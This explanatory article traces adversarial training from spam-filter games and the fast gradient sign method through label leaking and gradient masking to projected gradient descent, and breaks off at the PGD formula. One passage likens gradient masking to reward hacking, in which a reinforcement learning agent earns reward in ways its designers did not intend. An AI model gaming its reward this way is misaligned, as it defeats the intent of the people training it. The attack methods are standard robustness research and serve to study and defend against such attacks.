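# Adversarial training from gradient attacks such as FGSM to adversaries learned by reinforcement learning

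## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and agents that learn from reward

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust. Developers train the model on ordinary examples and also on inputs or situations that an adversary, usually another program, has picked because the current model fails on them. Most early work concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and the adversary was almost always a short calculation with the model's own gradient. For agents that act over many steps, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, researchers also trained a second agent to play the adversary by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Since 2022 researchers have also trained adversaries this way for language models.

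### A classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel brightnesses, x, and outputs a probability for each category. Its weights, θ, are adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine how it maps input to output. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 yields 4.6.

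A gradient is a list of slopes. For each number that one could alter, it gives the rate at which the loss rises when that number rises a little. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the standard update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y),$$

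where f is the network and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Each step moves the weights a little way downhill.

One can also hold the weights and the label fixed and treat the loss as a function of the picture, as Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) do in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel. Its signs show which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss. This gradient can be computed efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Backpropagation, which already computes the weight gradient by working backwards through the network's layers, computes this one too.

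### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines it as an input x′ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The definition assumes that a change this small doesn't alter the true category, so a person would still see the same object.

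The most common distance is the max norm, written ‖·‖∞, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. Under a max-norm budget the adversary may alter every pixel at once, but none by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues motivated such a limit by the precision of the data. An ordinary digital image stores each brightness in 8 bits and discards differences below 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to them. In practice researchers allow larger changes. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) collects results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and most of them use an ε of 8/255. The size of a budget can only be judged together with its norm. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture (32 by 32 pixels, three colours) by 8/255 is a change of about 0.03 in the max norm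 but about 1.7 in ordinary Euclidean length.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a deliberate search for failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the adversary may change, what it knows and what it wants. Some adversaries want any error, while others want a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, not the reverse. The writer can also change the program a great deal, as long as it still does its damage.

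A white-box adversary knows everything about the model, including its weights, so it can compute gradients. A black-box adversary has little or no inside knowledge and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs, which may include the model's probabilities or only its final label. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the term gray-box for cases in between, such as an adversary that knows the network's architecture but not its weights.

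Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, even though it sounds unrealistic for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Their reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from security engineering, which holds that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that robustness to white-box adversaries implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

A more serious weakness of the small-change threat model, as the same authors concede, is that it does not match what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. Carlini and colleagues answer that a model which fails against tiny pixel changes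 will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. This is a good reason to test models against tiny changes, but a much weaker reason to call a model safe if it passes.

Researchers often sum up an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which it achieves its goal. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that these rates have meaning only within a stated threat model, and that a rate for planting a hidden trigger in training data is not directly comparable with one for spoiling a robot's task with a printed patch.

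### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this aim into a formula. With M for the worst-case loss on a single example, it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,M(\theta, x, y)\,], \qquad M(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

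In the definition of M, on the right, δ is a change to the input and S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, for example all those with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. With the weights held fixed, the adversary looks for the allowed change to one picture that makes the loss largest. This is the inner maximisation. The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average of M over the pictures and labels in the data, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that average.

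Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this kind back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Bai and colleagues credit their use for neural networks to Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, but Huang and colleagues point to an earlier min-max discussion by Goodfellow's group.

In practice, training alternates between the two halves. In the procedure of Shaham and colleagues, the adversary computes a change for each example in a small batch while the weights stay fixed. The trainer then takes one ordinary step on the weights, using the changed pictures with their correct labels. The trainer does not have to differentiate through the adversary's search because, as Huang and colleagues proved under mild smoothness conditions, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the ordinary loss at the worst-case input. A change that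 fooled an earlier version of the classifier may not fool the current one, so Goodfellow and colleagues kept regenerating their examples against the current version instead of using a fixed set.

The objective is attractive because a low enough inner maximum for a given picture guarantees that no allowed change to that picture can fool the classifier. But this guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody knows how to compute in general for a large network. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. A practical adversary finds an allowed change, but its loss is only a lower bound on the maximum. Suppose the worst change to a picture would give a loss of 5, and the adversary finds one that gives a loss of 1. Training may reduce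 the 1 to 0.1 and leave the 5 unchanged. The training curves then look excellent, but a better adversary can still fool the model.

Much therefore depends on how the adversary searches, which the formula does not specify. The adversary can search for the "max" with a single step along the sign of the input gradient (the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM), with many smaller steps, or with a second network trained for the purpose. The allowed changes need not be changes to pixels. The search also accounts for much of the method's computation, since the adversary must repeat it throughout training. Vassilev and colleagues list this heavy computation as one drawback and a usual loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs as another.

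*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic data by setting a network that generates samples against one trained to tell them from real ones. Despite the word "adversarial" in their name, they are not a defence against adversarial examples.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards instead of the correct labels used to train a classifier. One example is the problem of balancing a pole hinged to the top of a cart on a track, which Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983 and which beginners still often meet first. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step the agent chooses an action, a push to the left or right. The physics produces the next state, and the agent receives a reward.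 In the widely used version documented in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the reward is +1 for every step. An episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

Mathematicians call such a problem a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

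An agent's observation is the information it receives about the state, which in the standard cart problem is all four numbers. An agent with a single camera image could see the angle but not the velocities, and its problem would be a *partially observable* MDP. An adversary can exploit the difference between state and observation. Schott and colleagues therefore separate attacks on what the agent observes from attacks on the dynamics of the environment. A false reading of the pole's angle does harm only if it changes the agent's next push, while a shove to the cart changes the state whatever the agent does.

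The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Usually it is a neural network that outputs probabilities, say 0.7 for a push to the left and 0.3 for a push to the right. The aim is a policy with a high expected return, the total reward over an episode:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t.$$

Here τ is the whole episode, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a full episode of 500 steps has a return of about 99, and an episode in which the pole falls after 20 steps has a return of about 18. The agent can tell a good push from a bad one only by the return, because every step gives a reward of +1, even the step in which the pole falls.

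A critic is a network that estimates expected return. It may estimate V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy, or Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. It can be trained before an episode ends, because the Bellman equation requires V(s) to equal the expected value of r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Suppose the critic estimates a value of 60 for the current state, the agent pushes the cart and receives a reward of 1, and the critic estimates 40 for the next state. With γ = 0.99, r + γV(s′) is 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6, so the trainer lowers the first estimate towards 40.6. Some agents need only a critic. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, estimates Q for every action and normally takes the action with the highest value.

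Other methods adjust the policy directly, and here they meet an obstacle that image classification does not have. The loss of a classifier is a known function of the network's output, so a trainer can differentiate it. The return also depends on the physics of the cart. The agent may not know the equations, and if the environment is a real machine or a closed game program, there may be nothing to differentiate. Policy gradient methods get around this with an identity:

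$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t) \Big],$$

where θ now stands for the policy's weights, and a_t and x_t are the action and observation at step t. The probability of an episode is a long product: the policy's probabilities for the actions, times the environment's probabilities for the starting state and for each change of state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so they vanish when one differentiates. What remains is the gradient of the policy network, which the trainer can compute, weighted by the return, which the agent has simply collected.

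For the cart, the algorithm runs 20 episodes with the current policy, which sometimes pushes left and sometimes right from the same position. It then makes the pushes from the longer episodes somewhat more probable and those from the shorter ones somewhat less, and repeats. This estimate of how to improve the policy is noisy, because a sensible push in a short episode also becomes less probable. Subtracting the critic's estimate from the return removes part of the noise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schott and colleagues count among the most effective current algorithms, also discourages large changes to the policy in any single update.

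An adversary can learn in the same way. A second agent chooses the shoves or the false readings and receives a reward for every fall. Its policy gradient then favours actions that bring the pole down sooner, and nobody has to write down or differentiate the physics that leads from a shove to a fall thirty steps later. If its reward is always the negative of the first agent's reward, the two are playing a zero-sum Markov game. FGSM needs one backward pass through the classifier for each picture, whereas this adversary has to play many episodes before it becomes effective.

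## Why the first practical adversary was a single gradient step (2004–2014)

Long before anyone attacked a deep neural network, spammers rewrote their mail to get past classifiers trained to filter it. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date research on such attacks from 2004 and complain that many later papers date it from 2014, when image classifiers became the favourite target.

### Spam filters as opponents

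Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Their filter was naive Bayes, a linear model. Each word raises or lowers a message's score according to how often it occurs in spam relative to legitimate mail, and the filter blocks messages that score above a threshold. The adversary gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses units for every change it makes, so if each added word takes away one unit, it can add up to 20 words without a net loss.

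A word is either in a message or not, so finding the successful disguise with the smallest total penalty for changes means solving an integer program, an optimisation over whole-number choices. The problem is NP-hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues made it manageable by rounding the scores. If the adversary can only add words, and every addition carries the same penalty, it starts with the words most typical of legitimate mail.

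Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The plain filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. They then built a second filter that accounted for the spammer's best move by estimating how likely it was that each incoming message was a disguised version of another. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. But the calculation requires the spammer's exact costs, which they admitted a real filter is unlikely to have.

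When the spammer and the filter kept responding to each other, the game never settled. The spammer added innocent-looking words, and the retrained filter stopped counting them as innocent. The spammer then dropped those words, and one round later the filter counted them as innocent again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that no spammer knows a filter's weights. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account and see which arrive. They trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave the attacker a dictionary of 23,000 English words. Against naive Bayes, the median successful attack changed 23 words and used 261,000 test messages. With only the 1,000 most common words, it changed 34 words and used 25,000 messages. These medians exclude the roughly 16% of runs in which the search never found a starting point. Lowd and Meek hoped that such measurements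 would lead to better filters, but they did not train one on the attacks.

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained linear classifiers against an adversary that could delete up to K features from every example, such as words from an email or pixels from a handwritten digit. They minimised the loss after the most harmful deletions, which is the kind of min-max objective that researchers later used for neural networks. The inner maximisation is easy here because each feature contributes its weight times its value to the score for the correct answer, so the adversary deletes the features with the K largest contributions. They could solve the whole training problem exactly by quadratic programming, but only for about a thousand examples with about a thousand features each.

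An attacker who knows a linear model can see from its weights which features matter. Some researchers once hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 test of a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive attack its developers could devise succeeded on only 0.025% of the samples. The gradient of the detector's score with respect to its input reveals the important features, although the developers suspected that the nonlinearity hid them from an attacker.

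*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) turned this observation into an algorithm. Each step changes a malicious file slightly to lower the detector's score. If the file is then further from the original than the budget allows, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. An optional term pulls the file towards known harmless ones, because the gradient may otherwise lead to regions without training data, where the score is unreliable. The attack worked on both support vector machines and neural networks. It closely resembles projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers adopted for training image classifiers only years later. Biggio and colleagues used the attack to measure how secure a classifier was, and did not train classifiers on the modified files.

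### Szegedy and colleagues: a strong attack that was too slow

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues came to gradient attacks for a different reason in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see which features of a picture a deep network relies on, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible.

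For a picture x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong category l, they wanted the shortest change r, in Euclidean length, that makes the network assign x + r to l. Since this is hard to solve directly, they minimised

$$c\,|r| + L(\theta, x+r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where m is the number of pixel values. The loss here is for the *wrong* category, so it is low when the network confidently gives the answer the attacker wants. The constant c sets the price of distortion. The optimiser, box-constrained L-BFGS, takes many steps, estimates the curvature of the function from recent gradients, and keeps every pixel within its range. Nobody knows the right c in advance, so they had to repeat the minimisation for a series of values.

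They found a nearly indistinguishable adversarial example for every picture they tried, on every network. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of simple networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got half of them right. Adversarial examples made for one network could also fool others. In one test, with the changes enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, they fooled a network trained on a different set of digit images 43% of the time, while random noise of that size fooled it 2.7% of the time.

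Szegedy and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples, mixing a pool of them into the ordinary training data and continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the MNIST test digits. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6% with weight decay alone, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The test digits were unaltered, because the aim was better generalisation. Accuracy improved only when the researchers also perturbed the outputs of the intermediate layers, with a separate pool for each layer.

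Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, wrote a year later that this kind of training had been impractical because it put a slow optimisation in the inner loop. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard timed that optimisation in *DeepFool* (2015). On a laptop, the L-BFGS attack took more than 4 seconds for one MNIST digit on a small convolutional network, and more than 50 seconds for one CIFAR-10 photograph on a larger one. At those speeds, attacking each of the 60,000 MNIST training digits once takes almost three days, and attacking each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures once takes about a month. Training usually passes over the data many times and needs new examples on each pass. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) took 20 and 180 milliseconds per picture on the same two networks, or 20 minutes and two and a half hours for the full training sets. Faster hardware would shorten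 all of these times, but FGSM was at least 200 times as fast as L-BFGS on both networks.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear model, for which one can write down the worst change exactly. The model's score is w·x, the sum of each input number times its weight. A change η to the input adds w·η to the score. A max-norm budget limits each input number separately, so an adversary that wants a higher score should raise each input with a positive weight and lower each input with a negative one. That choice is η = ε sign(w), and it shifts the score by

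$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where n is now the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. An adversary that wants a lower score reverses all the signs. The more inputs there are, the larger the shift, although no single input ever moves by more than ε.

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and converts its score s into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for the correct category. A picture with a score of 2 gets a probability of 0.88. If the adversary can change each input by up to ε = 0.05, it can lower the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per input, or by 5 across all 1,000. The score drops to −3 and the probability to 0.05.

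If a coin toss instead decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.05, the change is exactly as large as the adversary's in both the max norm and Euclidean length, but most of its effects on the score cancel. The typical shift in the score is 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16, which leaves the probability between 0.86 and 0.90. The model changes its answer only if the score falls below zero, which would take a random shift of more than 12 standard deviations.

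In a deep network, no single list of weights connects the pixels to the score. But for very small changes δ, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The adversary cannot influence the first term on the right. The second has the same form as w·η, with the input gradient in place of the weights, so it is largest when every entry of δ has size ε and the same sign as the corresponding entry of the gradient:

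$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is FGSM, which uses no line search or iteration. The sign function comes from bounding the perturbation in the max norm. With a Euclidean bound, the same argument gives a step along the gradient itself.

For logistic regression, the kind of linear model in the example above, FGSM finds the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with an ε of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, FGSM only approximates the worst case, but the researchers expected it to work because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Their main test case was a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. With the same ε, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence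 of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence about the cause of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that these examples lie in tiny pockets, each very improbable but close to almost every picture, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit along the FGSM direction, the network misclassified it across a wide, continuous range of ε. So the direction matters far more than the exact point, and one step is often enough to fool the network.

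A single step is still a crude attack. DeepFool, an algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, recomputes the linear approximation after every step. To fool one MNIST network, it needed changes less than half as large as FGSM's in the max norm and a fifth as large in the Euclidean norm.

### The 2014 training results

To train on these examples, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with a mixture:

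$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

The first part is ordinary training on the clean picture, and the second is training on its FGSM version. They set α to 0.5, their initial guess, and it worked well enough that they did not try other values.

They compared the result with networks trained on random noise. In one of these controls they added or subtracted ε at each pixel at random, and in the other they drew each pixel's change evenly from the range between −ε and ε. All the networks then faced FGSM examples made from MNIST digits:

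| Training of the maxout network | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| With random noise of ±ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| With evenly distributed noise up to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| With FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

In the controls, noise with the same budget gave almost no protection, so the protection came from the direction of the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this by the cancellation in the worked example. Random noise rarely makes a picture harder to classify and often makes it easier, so the network learns little from it. The 17.9% figure applies only to FGSM, and networks trained on one-step examples later failed against stronger attacks.

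"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) presented adversarial training mainly as a way to make fewer mistakes on ordinary digits. It reduced the original network's clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so this is ten fewer mistakes, which could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. Without adversarial training, this network overfitted slightly and got 1.14% wrong. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result at the time for networks that receive no information about which pixels are neighbours, though the paper called it statistically indistinguishable from a competing method's 0.79%. Even this small gain was unusual, since adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat.

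Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether FGSM examples made for one network fooled the other. Examples made with the adversarially trained network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the original, while those made with the original caused 19.6% on the adversarially trained network. They read this difference as a sign that the trained network was more robust, and it does point that way. With hindsight, the results also hint at a problem, because FGSM examples made with the trained network's own gradient caused an error rate of only 17.9%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one using examples made with another network, so the trained network's own gradient had apparently become a slightly worse guide to its weaknesses than the original network's.

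Goodfellow and colleagues noticed a related limitation. The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so its derivative is zero or undefined. When the trainer differentiates the mixed loss, no information passes back through the sign, and the model cannot "anticipate how the adversary will react" to a change in its weights. Huang and colleagues' result implies that this would not matter if FGSM found the true maximum, but it usually falls short. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks that a trainer can differentiate, such as adding a scaled gradient or rotating the input slightly. These reduced test error much less, which they thought was perhaps because such examples were easier to resist.

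In their training experiments, Szegedy and colleagues had needed to perturb the hidden layers, but Goodfellow and colleagues usually did better by perturbing only the input. When Goodfellow's group perturbed hidden units whose outputs have no upper limit, the network learned to make those outputs very large, so that a change of fixed size no longer mattered. The network cannot do this with pixels because their range is fixed.

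### Four conditions that image classification met

Biggio and colleagues had already published an attack with many gradient steps. Four conditions in image classification together explain why adversarial training still began with a single step, and why it relied on the gradient at all. Trainers needed a new attack for every batch, so each attack had to require little computation. They could differentiate the loss, and they knew the correct label. They could assume that a small change to an image left this label correct. Each image was also independent of the others, so an attack on one had no effect on the next.

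Goodfellow and colleagues argued explicitly that their method needed little computation, and they treated some of the other conditions as working assumptions. They did not compile this list, and the idea that these conditions explain their choice of adversary is an inference made in hindsight.

The first practical adversary used a single gradient step to save computation. FGSM adds one forward and backward pass per batch, while a 40-step attack adds 40. Goodfellow and colleagues describe FGSM as a way to speed up adversarial training, and they attribute the lack of earlier experiments to the amount of computation L-BFGS required.

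FGSM's formula contains the gradient of the loss and the label y. Both were available because researchers had built these networks to be differentiable and had labelled the training images. Many earlier adversaries had neither a usable gradient nor a continuous input. Lowd and Meek's spammer learned only whether a message had arrived, and Dalvi and colleagues' adversary could add only whole words. Decision trees have no useful gradient either, and Biggio and Roli note that attacking them requires a more complex method or a differentiable model as a stand-in. For images, researchers could have trained a second network to produce the changes, but it would have had to keep learning as the classifier changed, and it would only have approximated a direction that one backward pass already supplied.

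Trainers could label every adversarial example without asking a person because they assumed that small changes preserve the label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that imperceptibly small changes "do not normally change the underlying class". Goodfellow and colleagues compared their method to a learner that requests labels for new points from a "heuristic labeler", which copies them from nearby pictures. However, their ε of 0.25 allowed perceptible changes. It was about 64 times the precision of an 8-bit image, and that precision was their original motivation for a max-norm budget. They justified the larger ε separately, arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits.

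Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a case where the assumption probably failed. They continued training four trained networks only on FGSM examples, with ε large enough to fool the networks on 90% of pictures. Error on clean pictures rose for all four, for instance from 1% to 4.4% on an MNIST network and from 11.5% to 21.2% on a CIFAR-10 network, and some networks also became less robust. Their explanation is that such large changes can turn one digit into another, making the copied label wrong, and they show a 1 gradually becoming a 7 as the change grows. As further evidence, they trained on changes from their own attack, doubled and tripled in size, and this also made the network less robust. They acknowledge that Goodfellow and colleagues used a significantly different set-up, with clean pictures in the mixture, so the two results do not contradict each other.

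Goodfellow and colleagues' objective depends on the pictures being independent, though they don't say so. The loss is an average over separate pictures, so the adversary can solve one small problem for each, and the change that raises the loss most now is also the most harmful one overall. Dalvi and colleagues had made this point explicitly ten years earlier, when they set aside learning methods for Markov games, the games with a sequence of states used in reinforcement learning, because "classification is stateless".

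When balancing a pole on a cart, each push changes the state that later steps start from. The push that tips the pole furthest now may do less damage than one that sends the cart towards the end of its track, ending the episode thirty steps later. The gradient of a loss at the current step doesn't capture this difference. Control researchers, who work on such problems, had by then experimented with adversaries that learn.

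## How one-step training failed and stronger gradient attacks replaced it (2016 to the present)

Until 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a large classifier, Inception v3, on 50 machines and replaced 16 of the 32 pictures in each batch with adversarial versions. They chose ε at random for each picture because a network trained with one fixed ε resisted only changes of that size.

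### Label leaking

Strangely, FGSM's changes made pictures easier to classify for a network trained with FGSM. The network classified 76.6% of clean pictures correctly, but 88.7% of the pictures that FGSM had altered with an ε of 8/255.

This can happen because FGSM's formula contains the correct label. The adversary adds a pattern of small increases and decreases that depends on the label in a simple way, so a network can learn to infer the label from the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It disappeared when they built the examples without the true label or used an attack with many steps, whose output is harder to predict. They found that the MNIST network from the 2014 experiments also leaked labels, but for only 79 of the 10,000 test digits, too few for anyone to have noticed.

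The remedy was a one-step attack that moves the picture towards the category to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it does not need the true label. It seemed to work well. At an ε of 8/255, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 27.2% with ordinary training to 74.5% with adversarial training, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point.

But the same attack in 20 small steps, with an ε of 16/255, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, hardly better than the 0.7% of an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suspected that only much larger networks could resist such attacks. They were somewhat reassured that multi-step examples made with one network rarely fooled another, so an attacker without access to the weights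 would find them hard to use.

The true label may not have been the whole cause of the leak. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack did not use true labels. It argues that leaking is a natural result of one-step training, because for small changes a step along the clean picture's gradient can lower the loss. If so, besides learning to recognize the adversary's pattern, the network had developed a gradient that no longer pointed towards harmful changes.

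### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed why this happens. In one-step training, the trainer lowers the loss on the examples that FGSM finds. A network can achieve a low loss by becoming robust, so that no allowed change does much harm. But it can also achieve one by bending its loss function so that FGSM finds only weak examples:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

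Suppose a picture had only one adjustable number, which the adversary could change by up to 1 in either direction. Moving it to +1 gives a loss of 4, and moving it to −1 gives a loss of 0.2. If a tiny kink makes the loss rise to the left at the original picture, FGSM follows that slope to −1, where the loss is only 0.2. An adversary that first jumped to +0.5 would escape the kink and follow the slope there to +1, where the loss is 4. Because FGSM reaches only the 0.2, the training loss is the same as for a robust network, so training does not push the network to remove the kink.

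Researchers call this gradient masking. The model appears robust because its gradients have become useless to the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on the ImageNet network that Kurakin's group had trained. The one-step attack reached 19% of the highest loss that a multi-step attack could find on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The gradient's average length had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, but it pointed in a poor direction for increasing the loss.

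Following this example, their attack first moves every pixel up or down by ε/2 at random, then takes a gradient step with the remaining ε/2. At an ε of 16/256, it raised the network's error rate to 64.8%, compared with 26.6% under the plain one-step attack. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient first step. On an ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps worked better, with an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the random step followed by a gradient step.

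An attacker did not need the network's weights. One-step examples made with a different network, Inception v4, caused an error rate of 36.3%, ten points higher than those made with the trained network's own gradient. The poor transfer that had reassured Kurakin and colleagues applied only to multi-step attacks. Examples made with the trained network also fooled Inception v4 less often than examples made with an ordinary Inception v3 (31.1% against 39.2%). So training had weakened the FGSM examples the network produced, as well as getting the network used to them.

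Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a reinforcement learning agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Training adjusts the same weights that determine the attack's strength, and weakening the attack may be easier than withstanding it. They therefore generated some of the adversarial examples using other networks with fixed weights, so training could not weaken those examples. For one large ImageNet classifier, this reduced the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. The classifier came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition. Attackers who knew its weights could still defeat it with several gradient steps, or with the random step followed by a single gradient step.

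Some defences that did not use one-step training also masked gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were supposed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model, and found that seven relied on masked gradients.

Some of these defences passed each picture through a clean-up step with no usable derivative before classifying it. The attackers ran this step as usual when classifying the picture, but computed the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true of a step designed only to remove small disturbances. Other defences altered each picture at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks defeated six of the seven defences, reducing accuracy to 0% for four of them and to 5% and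 9% for the other two. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking. A one-step attack may beat a multi-step one, or an attacker without the weights may beat one who has them. Random search may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. An attack may fail even when it is allowed to replace the picture entirely. On the network from Kurakin's group, attackers without the weights had beaten those who had them by ten points.

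Two of the nine defences did not depend on masking. The weaker one kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about half the usual budget. The stronger one, adversarial training with a better adversary, kept 47% at the full budget of roughly 8/255.

### Projected gradient descent

That adversary was projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for training in 2017. It repeats a small version of the FGSM step:

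$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

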